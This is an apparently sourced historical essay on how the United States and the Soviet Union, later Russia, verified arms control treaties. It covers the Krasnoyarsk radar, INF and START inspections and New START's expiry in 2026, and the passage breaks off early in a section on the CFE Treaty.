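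### The commission in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union already had a place to settle disputes in this way, the Standing Consultative Commission, which they formally established in December 1972 to help carry out that year's SALT I agreements. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and any advisers it wanted, and the two teams met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either commissioner could ask for an extra session. The teams' first big task was to agree on rules for dismantling surplus weapons and notifying each other, which they finished in June 1974.

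The ABM Treaty let the commission consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". A government could therefore ask about something its satellites had detected without alleging a violation. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* describes how American intelligence analysts and policy officials studied the evidence in committees under the National Security Council. The American commissioner then acted on instructions the president had approved.

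Neither side could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended this rule in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid and had contributed substantially to the commission's success. He admitted the secrecy conflicted with the American preference for openness, but pointed out that the administration told several congressional committees about any specific understandings. He called the commission a "silent service" because its staff knew they would get no public credit.

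The American shelters over missile silos were a more routine problem. They protected construction work from the weather but also hid it from satellites. Because SALT I banned only "deliberate" concealment, whether a shelter violated the treaty depended on why it was there. SALT II instead banned shelters that impeded verification, whatever their purpose. It never entered into force, but the new wording settled the argument. The United States gave up little by accepting the change, so the case does not show how the same method would work on something a government badly wanted to keep.

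The commission became less useful as relations worsened. It was active under President Carter, but Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the Reagan administration heavily played it down in its first term, while public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. Antonia Chayes's *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (2006), which draws on the commission's classified minutes, describes much finger-pointing and little cooperation in the Reagan years. Officials used the meetings to score "gotchas", which they hoped would deter cheating. Chayes thinks the commission's greatest value was probably that the two sides kept talking, however stiffly.

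### Where a radar could stand

The ABM Treaty banned each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. It allowed each to defend two areas, which the two governments reduced to one in 1974. Negotiators paid special attention to large phased-array radars because a national missile defence would need a network of them. These radars steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study from an American defence think tank that favours firm enforcement, reports that the Soviet Union took about five to seven years to build one of these radars. The United States expected its satellites to spot such a radar long before it was ready.

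But both countries wanted radars to warn them of an attack, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars, but only "along the periphery" of the national territory and facing outward. A radar in that position can detect incoming missiles, but it can't follow them as they fly over the country or guide interceptors towards them.

The rule had two weaknesses. It did not define the periphery, and it did not cover radars built for other purposes, such as tracking satellites. The United States had wanted the right to approve large radars of that kind, then asked for at least advance notice, but Soviet negotiators refused both. A radar's legality could therefore depend on its purpose, which is harder to determine from photographs than its location.

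Soviet planners used the vagueness of the word "periphery" to put some early-warning radars, known as the Pechora type, as far as 400 km from the border. Chayes and Chayes consider it arguable whether these sites complied. The United States did not react, and some observers speculated that Moscow was testing how far it could go and took the silence as encouragement.

In July 1983 American intelligence found the radar near Krasnoyarsk. It was about 700 km from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed northeast across Siberia. Analysts thought construction had begun in 1981 or 1982, so the radar had gone unnoticed for a year or more, although the receiver building eventually stood some 270 feet tall. Koch and colleagues suggest that American analysts had no particular reason to search the region. On-site inspection would not have helped, because inspectors would first have needed to know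 where to look.

Former Soviet officials say that the radar was meant to fill a gap in their early-warning coverage, and that they had first considered a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north. Norilsk was remote, and building on permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. They say the government knew that Krasnoyarsk would violate the treaty, but expected the Americans to find the radar and treat it as a technical matter. American defence officials did not believe that construction costs explained the choice. If the Soviet account is true, the government weighed the saving from a violation against the reaction it expected and went ahead, which is the kind of calculation that the enforcement model assumes. American silence over the Pechora radars would have made that expectation more reasonable.

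### What the radar was worth

The radar's illegality was much clearer than any danger it posed. Podvig and Woolf conclude that it was part of the early-warning network, was unsuitable for directing a missile defence, and could not have meaningfully helped defend Soviet territory. In their view, the United States did not need to change its own forces to offset it. In 1986 the CIA also found that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track ballistic missiles, and that it closed the last gap in Soviet coverage.

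The Reagan administration took the violation more seriously. In early 1984 it told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, and a year later it dropped the qualification. By the end of 1985 it was arguing that the radar, together with other Soviet activities, some legal and some ambiguous, suggested that Moscow might be preparing a defence of the whole country. Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for directing such a defence, though Koch and colleagues note that the administration never made this accusation officially.

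It also told Congress that if Washington ignored small violations, they could become precedents for larger ones, an argument that did not depend on the radar's military value. The Pechora radars give this some support, since a doubtful site 400 km from the border came before an illegal one at 700 km. But nobody has shown that silence about the first site led to the choice of the second, and the permafrost at Norilsk may be enough to explain that choice.

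The standard of "adequate" verification, which requires only timely detection of militarily significant violations, does not resolve the question either. Podvig and Woolf estimate that the radar was not militarily significant. But a large radar takes longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so a government that waits to act until the radar is significant loses most of its warning time.

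### Six years of argument

The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983, a few months after finding it. The Soviet delegation replied that the radar would track objects in space, and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. The space-tracking claim was hard to believe because a radar for tracking satellites would point upward, while this one pointed towards the horizon and had no coverage directly overhead. Even critics of the administration's compliance policy found the explanation unconvincing.

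In 1987 Soviet officials let three members of the US Congress visit the site. The visitors agreed with parts of both governments' cases. They thought the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted it would be much use for tracking satellites. But they also thought it poorly suited to directing a missile defence, and said it was not yet a violation because construction had not gone far enough. Koch and colleagues reject that last point because the rule was meant to catch illegal radars well before they could work. A Soviet representative told Podvig in 2002 that his side eventually had to concede in the commission that the radar was ill suited to tracking space objects.

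Moscow also complained about new American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that the treaty allowed it to modernise its existing radars there. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had "some technical merit", though Moscow never managed to use it to cancel out the American charge.

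After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, ministers and heads of government took over the main discussions from the commission. In private talks, he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, seem to have dropped the claim about satellites and tried to bargain. They offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at Thule and Fylingdales. Later Gorbachev offered to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In September 1988 he proposed turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. The United States refused each offer and kept insisting that the Soviet Union tear the radar down to its foundations.

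In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that it was a "clear violation" and claimed the leadership had taken four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues find this hard to believe because the Politburo had reportedly approved the project. Shevardnadze himself had signed a November 1987 memorandum listing possible concessions.

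Dismantling went slowly. In April 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia convert what remained into a furniture factory, and by February 1993, according to press reports, the receiver building was down from nineteen storeys to five. American officials saw no sign that the conversion took place. Satellite photographs from 2017 show that the whole installation is gone.

### Why Moscow gave way

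The managerial reading begins with the fact that the ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute. Chayes and Chayes accept that Krasnoyarsk was widely seen as a deliberate and egregious breach, the exception among Soviet arms control disputes, but they say the administration never seriously pursued withdrawal. The quarrel in Washington over whether to call the radar a "material breach" was more serious than they suggest when they describe it as "mildly comic". Koch and colleagues report that the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted the declaration in 1988 partly because it might prepare the way for ending the treaty. The State Department opposed the declaration, and the administration never made it.

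The talks also resemble what Chayes and Chayes call jawboning. Soviet officials gave an explanation, and the Americans and outside visitors pointed out its flaws until the officials could no longer defend it. Podvig and Woolf think it helped that both governments understood what the dispute was about and that the evidence was clear enough to present in public. Koch and colleagues are less impressed by the commission, calling its discussions on the radar "largely pro forma" because neither delegation had authority to depart from its government's position. The two accounts are compatible, since the commission did not produce the settlement but was one of the places where the space-tracking claim lost credibility.

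But losing the argument was not enough to make Moscow give up the radar. Gorbachev's later offers asked for something in return, and for years each was refused. This looks more like bargaining than like a government embarrassed into obeying the law.

The enforcement reading relies mainly on linkage, the practice of making progress on one issue depend on another. In March 1987 President Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones. Nine months later he signed the INF Treaty, although the radar was still standing. The administration then applied the condition to START, saying publicly in August 1988 that it could not conclude a START treaty while the radar existed. American officials also reportedly warned their Soviet counterparts that the Senate might not consent to one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote that a state can punish a violation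 in this way, by withholding cooperation on something else.

Other penalties were weak or had little to do with the radar. In May 1986 Reagan ended his policy of observing the unratified SALT II treaty and sped up work on a new cruise missile, but he presented these steps as a response to Soviet violations in general. Koch and colleagues find no evidence that officials considered economic sanctions. Although they favor firmness, they conclude that the American response had no specific penalties or inducements. They think steady diplomatic pressure at the highest level was probably the most effective part of the response.

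The timing suggests that a change of government in Moscow mattered at least as much as American firmness. The United States pressed its case from 1983, but the Soviet position began to move only after Gorbachev took office. He wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending and more control over his armed forces, and giving up the radar served all three aims. Koch and colleagues rank American firmness first and Gorbachev second, but that ranking is hard to support because firmness alone had produced nothing under his predecessors. Firmness does seem to explain the form of the settlement. If Washington had accepted one of the earlier offers, the buildings might have remained, or the United States might have had to give up its own radars or its right to withdraw.

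Under both readings, it also matters that little was at stake militarily. In the punishment model from the previous section, a threat works if it outweighs the gain from cheating. A half-finished radar of doubtful value offered only a small gain, so the prospect of losing START could have outweighed it, even though Washington had already broken its own rule on linkage once. A government hiding something it considered vital might have held out much longer.

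### An American attempt to reread the treaty

The Reagan administration accused Moscow of violating the ABM Treaty while trying to loosen the treaty for itself. Shortly before the radar accusation became public, the administration had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to defend American territory against missiles. Such a defence was incompatible with the treaty. Podvig and Woolf write that the accusation gave the administration an argument against the programme's opponents. This helps explain why officials pressed the accusation so hard, though it doesn't make it false.

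The administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to fully develop and test a space-based system, a reading that became known as the "broad interpretation". Chayes and Chayes attacked this reading in a 1986 *Harvard Law Review* article subtitled "The Great Reinterpretation Caper". Congress held the programme to the traditional reading.

In their 1993 article, Chayes and Chayes treat the episode as a sign of the treaty's strength, because the administration tried to reinterpret the text rather than accept the political consequences of leaving. Their view is plausible, but the episode also shows a limit of settling disputes by argument. Each government had a legal theory that would have permitted what it already wanted to do. Moscow said its radar served a purpose the treaty did not restrict, and Washington interpreted the treaty in a way that would have permitted its tests. Congress could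 hold the American government to the older reading, but Moscow had no independent legislature that could have done the same when the Politburo approved the radar.

### Verification after September 2001

Antonia Chayes reconsidered verification in her 2006 article, at a time when the United States worried less about Moscow than about terrorists and smaller states. She writes that verification is meant to deter governments that might cheat and reassure those that comply. Satellites served both purposes fairly well during the Cold War because missile silos and radars were large and stayed in one place. But she had come to think that even then, the nuclear weapons themselves deterred far more than verification did.

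Chemical and biological programmes are much harder to see, and their equipment often has civilian uses. She writes that a sensor may fail to detect them from even 20 km away. Inspectors have to get close, which requires the host's cooperation, and the United States had not obtained enough of it from the countries that worried it most. Terrorist groups don't sign treaties, and she considers suicidal ones impossible to deter.

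She also returns to Fred Iklé's question about what should happen after a violation is detected, and she has little faith in the usual answers. Sanctions hurt ordinary Iraqis, and she doubts that they changed Saddam Hussein's policies. A threat of invasion may be believable, but it can give a government a reason to build weapons in secret. In passing, she describes the commitments in the Cold War treaties as seemingly shallow, much as Downs and his colleagues had ten years earlier.

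She still recommends cooperation. She thinks an imperfect verification system should be judged by whether a country is safer with it than without it, and that a country as powerful as the United States has much to gain from intrusive inspections and little to lose. She criticises Washington for demanding such inspections for years and then resisting them on its own territory, because other governments, including Russia's, had begun to copy its behaviour.

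## Inspecting missiles under the INF and START treaties

American satellites could find the radar near Krasnoyarsk because it was enormous and stayed in one place. The Soviet SS-20, the missile that led to the INF Treaty, was harder to track. It carried three nuclear warheads and rode on a twelve-wheeled truck that could operate away from its base. Washington could learn little from a photograph of one truck about how many others were under a roof. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), an official history finished in 1993, reports that the Soviet Union deployed 654 SS-20s between 1977 and 1987.

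Inspectors could look inside buildings, but the two sides had little experience with allowing inspections. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement among 35 countries, small teams of officers could visit large military exercises, and they made five visits in 1987. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to more than 340 inspections in its first year.

### Checking a ban

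The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. It still allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft, an exception that caused trouble thirty years later.

Each government first told the other which missiles and launchers it had at every site. A memorandum attached to the treaty listed them, and the parties updated the figures twice a year. They sent the updates through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two communications offices in Washington and Moscow they had agreed to set up three months before signing the treaty. The same offices carried notices of missile movements and of arriving inspectors. Harahan counts more than three dozen standard message formats.

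Each side then checked the other's lists through baseline inspections. In the 60 days from 1 July 1988, American teams of ten could visit 130 missile sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in the United States and western Europe. The inspectors landed at a designated airport and were escorted throughout. They counted what they found and compared it with the memorandum. Each side needed an agreed starting number to work out how many missiles the other had left after watching it destroy some.

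Inspectors also watched crews burn or blow up the rocket stages and cut up the launchers. For the first six months, the treaty let each side dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s this way. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The nuclear warheads survived, since each side could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying a missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the parties could reconfigure warheads for weapons the treaty did not cover. Tracking the warheads further would have required giving inspectors access to the most secret parts of both arsenals.

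After the last banned missiles left a base, inspectors made a close-out visit to confirm that they were gone. From then on, either side could make short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there, which left little time to hide a missile unit from both the inspectors and satellites. But neither side could demand to inspect a site that had never appeared on the lists.

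That gap mattered at least once, in early 1990, when East Germany disclosed that it had Soviet SS-23 missiles, one of the banned types. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. The Soviet government replied that it had handed them over before signing the treaty, so they no longer counted as Soviet. American inspectors had been visiting declared Soviet bases in two of those countries since 1988 without coming across the missiles.

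A ban makes such discoveries easier to interpret. Under the ban, a photograph of an SS-20 on a forest road would have been evidence of a violation, but it would have proved nothing if the treaty had allowed 300 of the missiles. A ban also prevents a country from using the flight tests, crew training and spare parts of a legal force as cover for a secret one. Podvig and Woolf note that Paul Nitze cited both the clarity of the treaty's text and its inspections as reasons for endorsing it.

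### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The ban on production raised a different problem, because the Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20. The SS-25's range was too long to fall under the treaty, but it came from the same plant that had assembled the SS-20, at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

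The negotiators responded by putting inspectors at the gate. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant and watch it day and night, though they could not go in. They could weigh and measure any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and scan it to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. They could also choose eight canisters a year to have opened, so the Soviets could never be sure that an SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister would go undetected. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, which the United States had offered for reciprocity.

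For SS-25s already in the field, the treaty let the United States ask the Soviet Union six times a year, for up to three years, to open the roofs of the launcher garages at a base and leave the launchers in plain view for twelve hours while satellites passed over.

Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the Americans at Votkinsk in 1991, described twelve-hour shifts in a small metal building full of equipment. The inspectors lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask permission a day ahead to leave, and the Russians often refused.

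The arrangement nearly broke down over the X-ray scanner, called CargoScan. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would store its magnetic tapes and protect people from radiation, and disputed that it was ready for use. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the two sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound while their governments talked. On 9 March the plant announced that it was taking the car away unscanned. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested that the Soviets were denying his government its rights under the treaty. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day without a scan.

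Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, his Soviet counterpart, and each government sent experts to the plant. After five days they agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet objections. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the scanner could still do its job after the changes and was running by the end of March. Chayes and Chayes could have used this as a clear example, since experts settled the dispute by adjusting the procedure, although it took a protest at ministerial level to bring them together. The right to open canisters also helped, because it gave the Americans another way to check a missile while they argued about the scanner.

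The United States carried out 452 inspections under the INF Treaty, not counting its permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, and escorted 270 visiting teams, according to a tally published by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missile covered by the treaty was eliminated. After that, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

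### Checking a ceiling

START I, which was in force from 1994 to 2009, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Inspectors could not count every warhead, since most sat on missiles in silos and submarines. The negotiators therefore assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type. Every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, however many it actually carried. Inspectors then only had to check a sample of missiles to confirm that none carried more than the number for its type.

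Under the counting rules, a bomber that did not carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry a dozen bombs, so both arsenals could be larger than the treaty's totals suggested. Negotiators accepted this because bombers take hours to reach a target and are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

Mobile missiles required an additional measure because an inspector who sees a missile at one base in May and another at a second base in June cannot tell whether they are the same missile. START I gave each mobile missile a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner reported to the other side along with the missile's location. An inspector could check the number against the reported list. A single unlisted missile would be a violation even if the country was below its ceiling, much as any missile would be under a ban.

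START I also went further than SALT II on telemetry from flight tests. It banned encryption, with a few exceptions, and required each side to hand over recordings after every test. Engineers can use the changes in a missile's speed to estimate how much weight it can carry and how many warhead releases it simulated. Those estimates helped them check whether the number of warheads assigned to that type of missile was right.

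In January 2009 the Obama administration inherited two overlapping treaties, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (2026). START I had strong verification but would expire that December, while the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had much lower limits but no verification provisions. New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, combined low limits with inspections. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, including those not ready for use. The two countries had until February 2018 to meet these limits.

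New START still counted each bomber as one warhead, but for missiles it dropped the fixed numbers and counted the warheads actually loaded. This suited both militaries, which could put one warhead on one missile and three on its neighbour. But a missile's type no longer determined how many warheads to count, so each side had to declare the number on individual missiles and let the other check. Every missile and bomber now had an identifier, and the parties exchanged full data every six months and reported most changes within days. However, they gave up permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and shared telemetry on no more than five launches a year. The telemetry would have been more useful if the treaty had set new limits on a missile's total carrying capacity.

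### One New START inspection

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight at places such as storage depots and repair plants.

The United States notified Russia through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 32 hours before its team landed, without naming the base the team wanted to see. Up to ten inspectors flew to Moscow or Ulan-Ude, where Russian escorts met them and examined their equipment. The team leader then named the base. Within an hour, the Russians had to stop moving missiles and launchers in or out of the base, and they had a day to take the team there.

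At the base, Russian officers briefed the Americans on the deployed missiles and the number of warheads on each one. The Americans then picked a missile. They had not revealed their choice beforehand, so the Russians could not prepare it. The crew exposed the front end of the missile, first moving it to a building for viewing if necessary, and put a separate cover over each warhead. The covers hid the warheads' shape, which could reveal something about their design, but had to let the inspectors count them. If the front end held another object that the Russians said was not a warhead, such as a decoy, the Americans could use a neutron detector to check that it was not nuclear.

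The inspectors counted the covered objects, compared the total with the briefing, and read the missile's identifier. Both sides then signed a report. If the number or anything else looked wrong, the team recorded an ambiguity, and the matter could go to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission.

Inspecting ten missiles a year can expose large-scale cheating in a force of several hundred, provided that the cheater cannot predict which missiles will be chosen. As an invented example, suppose that a country puts an extra warhead on one in ten of its missiles and lies about it in the briefings. Ten independent random picks have a 65 per cent chance of hitting at least one false declaration, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65, and over two years the chance rises to 88 per cent. If only one missile in a hundred carries an extra warhead, the chance over two years is just 18 per cent, but an extra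 warhead on three missiles out of 300 would change very little. Sampling cannot detect a missile hidden somewhere else, which the identifiers, notifications and satellites were meant to find.

By early 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Each side was allowed 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them over the nine full years before the pandemic, so they had used nearly all of their inspections. In the last full exchange of data, in September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 warheads and Russia declared 1,549, one below the limit of 1,550.

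### The red box

Podvig and Woolf describe a case in which the commission for START I had to deal with something more serious than a miscount.

In the early 2000s Russia was retiring its old missiles with multiple warheads. The only long-range land-based missile it was producing, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead, so the number of warheads in its land-based force was set to fall steeply. The practical solution was to put several warheads on the Topol-M, but START I prohibited increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile. Russia could not simply rename the missile either, because a new type had to differ substantially from the old one, for example by weighing at least 10 per cent more at launch.

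In 2007 Russia flight-tested a Topol-M with multiple warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. By all indications, both governments knew this at the time.

Washington decided not to treat the matter as a violation, and the commission looked for a way to fit the missile into the treaty. Inspectors are supposed to be able to tell a new type of missile from an old one by a visible difference connected with how it works, but the RS-24 had no such difference. In December 2007 the parties agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar and attach a removable red section to the front of its canister so that inspectors could identify the missile.

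The box let inspectors count the two missiles separately, but it did not address the rule against adding warheads. Podvig and Woolf say only that the American decision was political. It was probably an easy one, because in mid-2009, the last year of START I, Russia's total under the treaty was below 4,000 warheads, far under the ceiling of 6,000. An advocate of enforcement might object that the parties had written the rule for this kind of relabelling and dropped it the first time it mattered. New START then removed the issue by letting each side put as many warheads as it liked on any missile within the overall limit.

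### The 9M729 cruise missile

The INF Treaty's last dispute also concerned whether two missiles were the same, but this time the parties did not want to settle it. In 2013 the United States raised concerns with Russia about a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, and in 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

The charge rested on the treaty's test rules. A country could test a cruise missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It could also test a ground-launched cruise missile from a mobile launcher if the missile's range was under 500 km. According to the United States, Russia had flown the 9M729 beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and later flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each set of tests could pass as legal by itself, but together they meant that Russia had a mobile ground-launched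 missile with a forbidden range.

Russia apparently answered that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. The dispute was therefore about whether the two missiles were identical, and the United States held the evidence that they were. Podvig and Woolf write that by all indications this evidence was convincing, and that the United States showed it to some NATO allies, who agreed. But the United States never released it to Russia or the public. For years it did not formally name the missile, though it insisted it had told Russia enough to identify it. It gave the name in late 2017 and publicly described the violation a year later.

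Russia made accusations too, saying that the target missiles in American missile defence tests had forbidden ranges and that armed drones were in effect ground-launched cruise missiles. Its most persistent complaint was about the launchers at American missile defence sites in eastern Europe. The US Navy uses the same launcher, the MK-41, to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, so Russia argued that the United States could also fire them from land. The United States denied all three charges.

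The treaty's Special Verification Commission did not take up the matter until late 2016, more than two years after the public accusation. Podvig and Woolf think this delay hurt, and that the talks also suffered because the two sides had no agreed facts, unlike in the Krasnoyarsk case. The Obama administration also seems to have required Russia to admit the violation, even as an inadvertent one, before the talks could progress. Russia refused and said it did not know what it would have to correct.

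In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed the 9M729's launcher and canister near Moscow and invited foreign military attachés. Officers said the missile had a range of 480 km, slightly less than an older model's because its warhead was heavier. The United States and its main allies stayed away. A launcher and a closed canister could show the missile's size but not how much fuel it held or how far it had flown. At a meeting in Geneva earlier that month, the two sides had failed to narrow their differences. Russia wanted the display to count as an answer and its own complaints about the MK-41 to be addressed, while the United States would accept only the verified destruction of the missiles and launchers.

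The United States had declared Russia in material breach in December 2018 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. The treaty ended on 2 August. In October 2020 President Putin offered mutual inspections, in which Russian experts would visit the American launchers in Europe and Western experts would visit bases in Kaliningrad to confirm that no 9M729s were there. Such visits could have answered both complaints, at least for those places, but nothing came of the offer. Five years later Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If they were right, the American charge about the missile's range was correct.

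Podvig and Woolf blame both the process and the treaty. In 1987 the negotiators had designed the inspections to remove existing missiles, not to measure new ones, and the inspections had ended twelve years before the dispute began. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range was also vague. Even with better rules, the INF Treaty might not have survived. Russia had voiced doubts about it for years, and the Trump administration was also sceptical, partly because the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. In the red box case, the parties found a technical solution to a much clearer conflict with the rules because both still wanted the treaty.

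### New START without inspectors

New START outlived the INF Treaty, but its inspections soon stopped. The United States and Russia halted them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In early 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years, and according to the Congressional Research Service they held two rounds of talks that year on a possible successor. They scheduled no more after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that Russian bases were temporarily closed to inspectors, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. It then called off a meeting of the commission that could have discussed the dispute. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty for refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

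Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START the next month. He said Russia could not allow Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits and would go on announcing missile launches under an older agreement. Washington responded in kind during 2023 by withholding its six-monthly data, most of its notifications and its telemetry, and by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors.

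Each side now had only its own satellites and the other's word to judge whether the limits were being kept. In a January 2025 report, the State Department judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but that it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. Satellites can count silos and submarines, which supports the first judgment, but they cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile. Without inspections, the United States could not determine whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit. A small excess would have mattered little militarily, but the uncertainty would have grown as the last inspection data became older.

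In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He added a condition against upsetting the balance, in particular by building up missile defences, according to *Reuters* (2026), Fakti.bg's Bulgarian summary of the news agency's reporting. President Trump called the idea good, but his government never formally replied. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time in more than fifty years.

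The day after, the Kremlin said that Russian and American negotiators had agreed in Abu Dhabi that new talks should start soon (*Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Axios had reported that the negotiators were discussing an informal deal to observe the limits for at least six months, but Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that an informal extension was hard to imagine in this field. The same meetings restored high-level contact between the two militaries, which had lapsed in 2021. American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a treaty with more members, and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day.

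### What remained in late 2026

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It set no date for this and did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, adds that Putin had offered to keep respecting New START's main limits while negotiators worked on a replacement, and that Trump refused.

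Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026). Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would keep working on the subjects raised in Shenzhen but had planned no three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ushakov*.

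By then nothing was left of New START's inspections, data exchanges or limits. The treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites had also lapsed, though the satellites were still working. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the two countries still carried out several older measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They warned each other before certain missile launches, under a 1988 agreement, and kept the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers open around the clock. These measures help prevent false alarms, but notice of a test launch does not show how many missiles a country has deployed or how many warheads are on them.

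The United States wanted any new treaty to include China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China refused, saying that the United States and Russia had far more. Portal Obronny, which puts their stockpiles at 3,700 and 4,400 warheads, argues that China has a more basic objection to inspection. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its force has to survive an attack, and a small force survives partly because the attacker does not know where everything is. The lists of sites and serial numbers that START relied on would give an attacker that information. American and Russian negotiators had faced the same worry about mobile missiles, but their countries had thousands of warheads to fall back on, many of them on submarines at sea.

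The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests an option that would be less demanding for China, in which all three countries voluntarily promise to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to pass that number even if it loads every launcher it has. Beijing would therefore give up little, and the countries could check much of the promise by using satellites to count silos, submarines and airfields. The promise would not limit warheads, however, and the Council warns that such an agreement could become unstable without formal verification.

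## Counting tanks and aircraft in Europe

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks and aircraft to stop either alliance from massing enough equipment for a surprise invasion. That month they declared a total of about 200,000 weapons. START tracked mobile missiles one by one, but the CFE covered too many weapons for that, so it relied on declarations, visits to a sample of sites and supervised destruction.

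### Ceilings and zones

The treaty covered five classes of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance had the same ceilings and divided them among its members, and no country could hold more than about a third of the total. The table compares the ceilings with the holdings that the two alliances declared in November 1990. The ceilings come from the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (2023), and the holdings come from an official American history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

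| Class | Ceiling for each alliance | Warsaw Pact declared | NATO declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
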